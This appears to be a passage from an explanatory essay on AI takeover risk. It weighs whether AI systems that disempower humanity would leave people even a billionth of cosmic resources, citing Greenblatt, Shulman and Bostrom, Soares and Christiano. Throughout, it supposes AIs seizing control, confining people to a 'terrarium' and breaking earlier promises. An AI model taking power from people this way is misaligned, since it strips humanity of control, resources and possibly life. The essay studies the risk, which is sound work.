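Even a tiny share could be enormous by present standards. A billionth of 10^20 stars is 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person now alive. But people might get far less than that, perhaps Earth or only a shelter. Greenblatt's billionth is an estimate of what the AI loses by sparing people, mostly because of the delay, and none of it has to go to them.

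Whether a tiny share for people would be unfair depends partly on who else has a claim. Nobody made the galaxies, so on Steiner's view an AI couldn't claim them merely because it arrived first. If the AI had no interests and nobody else was out there, people could reasonably claim nearly everything. If there were also conscious digital minds with equal claims, the human share would be smaller, but it would fall to a billionth only if there were about 8 quintillion of them. Shulman and Bostrom proposed reserving 0.01 per cent for people, which is 100,000 times as large as a billionth.

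Some of the loss would appear only in the distant future. The essay on disempowerment points out that people with few resources could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs that ruled them. A small store of energy would also limit how long people could live after the stars burned out. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls it a cosmic tragedy to confine humanity to a "terrarium", even a happy one.

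A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. If so, it would be misleading to warn them of death when the real danger was confinement. Soares replied that he did expect people to die and thought confinement was unlikely. He also suspected that many people would, on reflection, want more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Christiano wanted a more accurate estimate of the death toll, but he didn't think it should greatly change how seriously anyone takes the risk, because even a 10 per cent chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable.

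People who survived on a small share of resources would also have no way to defend it. The essay assumes that AIs could keep their own values and their descendants' values from drifting for as long as they exist. If those values did drift, people couldn't enforce any earlier promise and would keep their resources only as long as the AIs allowed it, like the powerless creatures Hume imagined.
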